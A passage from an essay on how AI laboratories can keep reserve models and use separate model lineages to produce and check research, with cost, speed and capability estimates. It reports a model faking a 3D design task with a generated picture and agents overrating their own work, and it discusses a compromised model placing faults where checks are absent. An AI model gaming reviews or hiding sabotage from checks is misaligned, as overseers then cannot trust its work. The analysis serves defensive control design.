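Whether a sibling model is a good substitute depends on why the first model is unavailable. If the supplier has withdrawn it, its earlier results are as reliable as before, and a sibling can often take over with few changes. If the laboratory has stopped trusting it, the sibling may have the same fault. A model from another company is more useful then, but one government order could remove both models if the two companies are subject to the same rules. A laboratory that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it when the supplier's service is down, though it needs the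 legal right to do so.

### What must a second source include?

An account with another supplier isn't enough, because a replacement that takes a month to prepare won't be ready before a nineteen-day interruption ends.

The laboratory first needs prompts that it has tested on the reserve judge. The main judge might mark 10% of a set of transcripts as dishonest while the reserve judge marks 16% of them. If the laboratory switched without knowing this, the model under development would suddenly seem much less honest. Both judges and human reviewers should score the same transcripts before any switch, so that the laboratory knows which judge is more accurate and can compare results from before and after. It should repeat the comparison whenever either judge or its prompt changes.

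The tools around the model also need testing. In one automated evaluation, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental *scaffold*, the software that lets a model take actions, as with the standard one. A laboratory that tests its reserve model with a scaffold built for another model may therefore badly underestimate the reserve model. Laboratories should also store prompts, test data and past results somewhere they can still reach if the main supplier's service goes down.

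Getting permission to use a second supplier can take longer than the technical work of switching. Legal and security staff should decide before an emergency which data that supplier may receive. Even unused access increases what a model could reach, so a named person should issue the credentials only when the laboratory switches, with the same limits that applied to the first model.

Finally, some staff need to be able to do the step without any model. They may be too slow to replace the model entirely, but they can handle the most urgent cases and check whether the reserve model is working properly. A team that has accepted code it doesn't understand, as Anthropic warned could happen with its evaluation tools, may have nobody who can do this. The laboratory can test whether it is prepared by switching off the main model for a day and having the reserve model and the staff complete a real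 task.

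## What does separation cost in speed and capability?

Having separate models do and check everyday work takes more computing and time than keeping a reserve model ready. It also often means giving part of the job to a weaker model.

### Three versions or one review?

*Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a widely watched set of benchmarks. Three full versions of a task would therefore cost about $80. The model costs $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $40 per million written, so a reviewer that read 200,000 tokens and wrote 10,000 would cost $1.60 + $0.40 = $2, or about 8% of the cost of the original work.

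Reading the work is sometimes not enough, though. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, and human evaluators decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one project in which GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and submit pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture. A reviewer could catch this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file.

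The center built an automated judge to do such inspections and tuned it on older models, whose true success rate was 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 were 18.8% and 8.3%. A laboratory that relies on cheap reviews therefore has to keep paying people to recalibrate them as the models under review improve.

The computing itself is getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a tripled bill returns to its old level after:

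ln 3 / ln 13 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months

Prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score, by a factor of about 75 a year. Two years later, they fall by a factor of 4.7 a year. The wait would then grow from about three months to eight and a half. These prices cover only answering benchmark questions. A reader commenting on the article pointed out that they leave out retries, checking and human sign-off, and expected the full cost to fall much more slowly.

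Falling prices also help less at the frontier, where a laboratory wants the newest model rather than last year's capability at a lower price. If it spends everything it saves on a stronger model, three versions still cost three times as much as one.

When chips are scarce, a laboratory that produces two extra versions of a project gives up two other projects it could have run. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, although capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. If a laboratory's capacity grew at that rate, tripling all its agents' work would use up almost nine months of growth. The laboratory could save its own chips by buying the extra versions from another supplier, but it would pay that supplier's full price.

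### How much worse is the second model?

Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2 lists the model's success rate on the Remote Labor Index as 41.3%, compared with 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A laboratory that gave half of such projects to each model would succeed on about 31%, a quarter fewer than if Fable 5.2 did them all. The same page shows smaller gaps on other work.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Half each | Relative loss |
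|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 41.3% | 20.8% | 31.1% | 25% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 46.4% | 10% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1% | 42.8% | 46.0% | 6% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 71.4% | 4% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (software engineering) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 67.7% | 3% |

The freelance projects include a lot of 3D modeling, video and graphic design, so the rows for science and software are better guides to what a research laboratory would lose. Choosing a different partner can remove the loss. On AutomationBench, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%, so sharing the work with it would have slightly raised the average.

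The gap on the Remote Labor Index also appeared with a single release, Fable 5.2. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, less than GPT-6 Astra. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 65% on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research projects. Later in November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark that includes alignment research, but found it weak at software engineering. A laboratory that built its whole pipeline around one model family would have had the second-best model for part of the year anyway.

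Assigning each kind of work to the model that does it best further reduces the loss from separation. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra achieved a record score in mathematics but trails Fable 5.1 in software. However, like dividing projects into fixed stages, this approach lets each model affect more projects.

Duplicating a project avoids the loss of capability altogether, if somebody can tell which result is better. Suppose Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra both attempted every freelance project. If their successes were independent, at least one of them would succeed on:

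0.413 + 0.208 − (0.413 × 0.208) ≈ 53.5%

If GPT-6 Astra succeeded only on projects where Fable 5.2 also did, the figure would stay at 41.3%. The actual figure is probably in between, because models tend to fail on the same projects.

### Is it better to ask the best model again?

A laboratory willing to pay for several attempts could take them all from its best model instead of using different models. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. In a *mixture of agents*, several models each write an answer and another model combines them. Replacing the different models with repeated answers from the single best one improved the result by 6.6 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, and by an average of 3.8 points on tests of knowledge, code and mathematics. Adding weaker models usually lowered the average quality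 of the answers, and the added variety did not make up for the loss. Mixing different models did slightly better only when they were about equally good and had different strengths.

Later results are mostly similar. Neither Kohli's panel of judges nor Nogueira and colleagues' combinations of coding models clearly beat the best single model, although Amazon's panel did. Kohli also explains that an earlier study seemed to favor panels because it compared them with the average judge. A panel can easily beat its average member and still do worse than its best one.

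These experiments measure answer quality when no model is compromised. If all ten answers come from one compromised model, they are all suspect, however good they look. A laboratory that mixes models gives up a few points to help protect against this, and the loss is small when the second model is nearly as good as the first.

### Waiting for reviewers

Parallel versions add less delay than sequential checks. Suppose a project has four stages that each take a model 45 minutes. With three parallel versions, the laboratory waits for the slowest, which takes 20% longer than usual, and then spends 15 minutes comparing the results.

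| Arrangement | Total time |
|---|---|
| One version, no checks | 3 hours |
| Three parallel versions, compared at the end | 3 hours 51 minutes |
| A model reviews each stage for 15 minutes | 4 hours |
| A person reviews each stage and takes 4 hours to reply | 19 hours |
| Three parallel versions, and one reply from a person at the end | 7 hours 51 minutes |

Rejected work makes serial review slower still. If a reviewer sends back a share r of all attempts, each stage needs an average of 1/(1 − r) attempts. For n stages, with working time t and review time c:

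expected total time = n(t + c) / (1 − r)

If reviewers reject one attempt in five, the total time rises from 4 hours to 5 when the reviewer is a model, and from 19 hours to almost 24 when the reviewer is a person. Most of the time with a human reviewer is spent waiting for answers, so a laboratory saves more time by getting those answers sooner, or needing fewer of them, than by buying faster models.

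The calculation assumes that the laboratory has enough chips to run three versions at once. If the versions have to take turns, they need at least nine hours. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a mode that writes up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price. Using this mode only for the four model reviews could cut them from 60 minutes to about 24, for about $8 more.

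A review can also save time. The Center for AI Safety added a critic agent to its freelance tests because the working agents overrated their own work. The critic inspected each result as a demanding client would, and the worker revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. This improved the results, although the center doesn't mention using a critic from another model family.

### What the Manhattan Project lost and gained

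Handing work from one model to another also loses context. The second model has to reconstruct why the first excluded certain data or abandoned an approach, which may be impossible if the boundary lets through only a table.

The best-known dispute about this cost comes from the American project to build the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who took charge in September 1942, wrote in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that people should know everything their own job required "and nothing else". He thought this rule improved efficiency as well as security, because it kept everyone on their own task.

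The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress in late 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed work on the atomic bomb by about eighteen months. He said scientists already had the facts showing that a uranium bomb was practical, but failed to put them together because the facts were in different compartments.

The two men were partly describing different periods, since the government had decided to pursue a uranium bomb before Groves arrived. Neither was a neutral witness, as Groves was defending his own policy and Szilard was campaigning against military control of atomic research. Nobody can test the eighteen-month figure by rerunning the project.

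Richard Feynman described a smaller case at the Los Alamos laboratory in his talk *Los Alamos from Below*. Technicians there ran long calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what they were for, and finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they invented better methods, worked nights, and finished nine problems in three months. Part of the gain came from running several problems at once.

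Los Alamos was more open than the rest of the Manhattan Project, and it also had one of the project's worst leaks. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the staff, passed details of the plutonium bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

Groves wanted to limit what each person could reveal, whereas a laboratory worried about bad research mainly wants to limit what each model can change. The laboratory can therefore explain the purpose of the work to every model and still keep their solutions separate, which should avoid much of what slowed Feynman's technicians. This doesn't help when the work is too confidential to send to an outside supplier, because the laboratory then faces the same choice as Groves.

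### Do varied groups make better discoveries?

Separation might pay for part of its cost by producing better research. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that scientific breakthroughs are more likely to come from diverse groups of AI agents than from a single superintelligent one. They give three reasons:

- A varied group explores more possible solutions, and one member can continue from a point where another is stuck.
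- It is slower to settle on a plausible wrong answer. For decades most doctors blamed stomach acid for ulcers, partly because one influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept the bacterial theory alive, and it proved correct.
- Some members can be cautious while others pursue unlikely ideas, which is hard for one researcher to do at the same time.

The first reason rests partly on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. It shows that, under certain conditions, a diverse group of problem solvers can be expected to outperform a group of the best individuals. One condition is that for every solution short of the best, somebody in the pool can improve on it. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the conclusion follows almost entirely from assumptions of this kind.

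Today's models probably don't meet that condition. If they all share a blind spot, none of them can correct the others, and the evidence on correlated errors suggests that shared blind spots are common. Jiang and colleagues (2025), whom Kohli cites, found that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions, even across model families.

Anthropic's automated researchers did better from varied starting points, which is some evidence that separation can also help capability. But they were all copies of one model, so a laboratory can get some of the benefit of variety without using models from separate lineages.

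The history of science supports both sharing and separation. Singer and Garzino Demo cite the discovery of DNA's structure, in which James Watson and Francis Crick built their model with the help of Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data. That advance depended on one group's data reaching another, which strict compartments would have prevented. The ulcer case supports separation, since the researchers who turned out to be right had not followed the consensus.

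Adding a second model lineage is therefore most likely to be worthwhile when models propose explanations and experiments. For work with one right answer, the evidence gives little reason to expect two lineages to do better than the best model alone.

### Which results deserve a second version?

Ron and colleagues point out that producing many versions of a program is now straightforward, whereas it used to require recruiting separate teams of people. A laboratory could in principle duplicate everything, but it can get most of the benefit with far fewer resources.

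Suppose a laboratory has 100 results, 5% of them faulty. Ten of the 100 are shared tools or datasets, and a fault in any of these would damage 50 later results, while a fault in any of the other 90 would damage only that result. Producing a second version of a result with a model from another lineage exposes 60% of faults, which the laboratory then corrects.

| What the laboratory duplicates | Extra versions | Expected number of damaged results |
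|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 29.5 |
| A random tenth of all results | 10 | 27.7 |
| The ten shared items | 10 | 14.5 |
| The shared items and a random tenth of the rest | 19 | 14.2 |
| Everything | 100 | 11.8 |

Duplicating only the shared items prevents 85% of the damage that full duplication would, with a tenth of the extra work. Duplicating a random sample of the ordinary results prevents very little damage directly, but without it a hostile model could infer that nobody duplicates those results and put its faults there. If the model spoiled ten of the 90 ordinary results, duplicating a random tenth of the 90 would give the laboratory about a 47% chance of exposing at least one spoiled result. The laboratory should draw the sample after the work is finished, so that the model can't do the sampled results properly and spoil the others.

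The Remote Labor Index duplicates the work of judging. Three people independently evaluate each result and the majority decides, according to Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations. This is a sensible use of money because every published score depends on those verdicts.

A simple rule for whether to pay for a check compares its cost with the rework it would prevent. Let q be the probability that a result is faulty, h the probability that the fault would otherwise stay hidden until others had built on it, and d the probability that the check exposes it. R is the number of results the laboratory would then have to redo, and k is the cost of the check as a share of the cost of one result. The check pays for itself if:

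R > k / (q × h × d)

A full second version has k = 1. With q = 5%, h = 80% and d = 60%, making one is worthwhile once about 42 results depend on the first version. A review that takes 8% as much work and exposes only 40% of faults is worthwhile once five results depend on the first version. For faults that would soon crash a program, h might be only 20%, which would raise the threshold for a second version to about 167 results.

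The rule counts only the time and resources needed to repeat research. It would set the threshold much too high for a result that the laboratory uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, because a mistake there could do far more harm than having to redo the work. The probability q is also uncertain, and an estimate based on ordinary mistakes will be too low if the model is compromised.

A laboratory often can't tell in advance which results others will use. It can wait until a second or third project is about to build on a result, then duplicate that result from the saved raw data.

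### Who pays for caution in a race?

Competition makes even a good separation rule hard to follow. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and by November 26 Kan and colleagues had ranked an OpenAI model above it on their benchmark. When leads are that short, managers will notice a two-week delay immediately, but they will see the benefit of separation only if the laboratory later loses trust in a model. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the model's own tests under time pressure, which shows how a deadline can weaken separation even if nobody decides to abandon it.

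A laboratory that cares only about speed would lose about five weeks a year if separation slowed its research by 10%. If a compromised model would force it to repeat 26 weeks of work, and separation would prevent this entirely, separation saves time only if the chance of such a compromise is above 20% a year. Many laboratories would put the chance lower and skip separation. If duplicating only the most important results slows research by 2%, the break-even chance falls to 4%.

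The laboratory can reduce the delay further by letting work continue while a check is running. It would mark the unchecked result and anything built on it as provisional, and require the check to finish before any step that is hard to reverse, such as a large training run or a release. Provisional results may pile up, however, and the team may come under pressure to approve them all without careful checking just before the deadline.

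A bad safety result would also harm people outside the company, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing one. A rule requiring the same separation of every competitor would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful, but it would have to cover foreign competitors too, and inspectors would need to see which models did which work.
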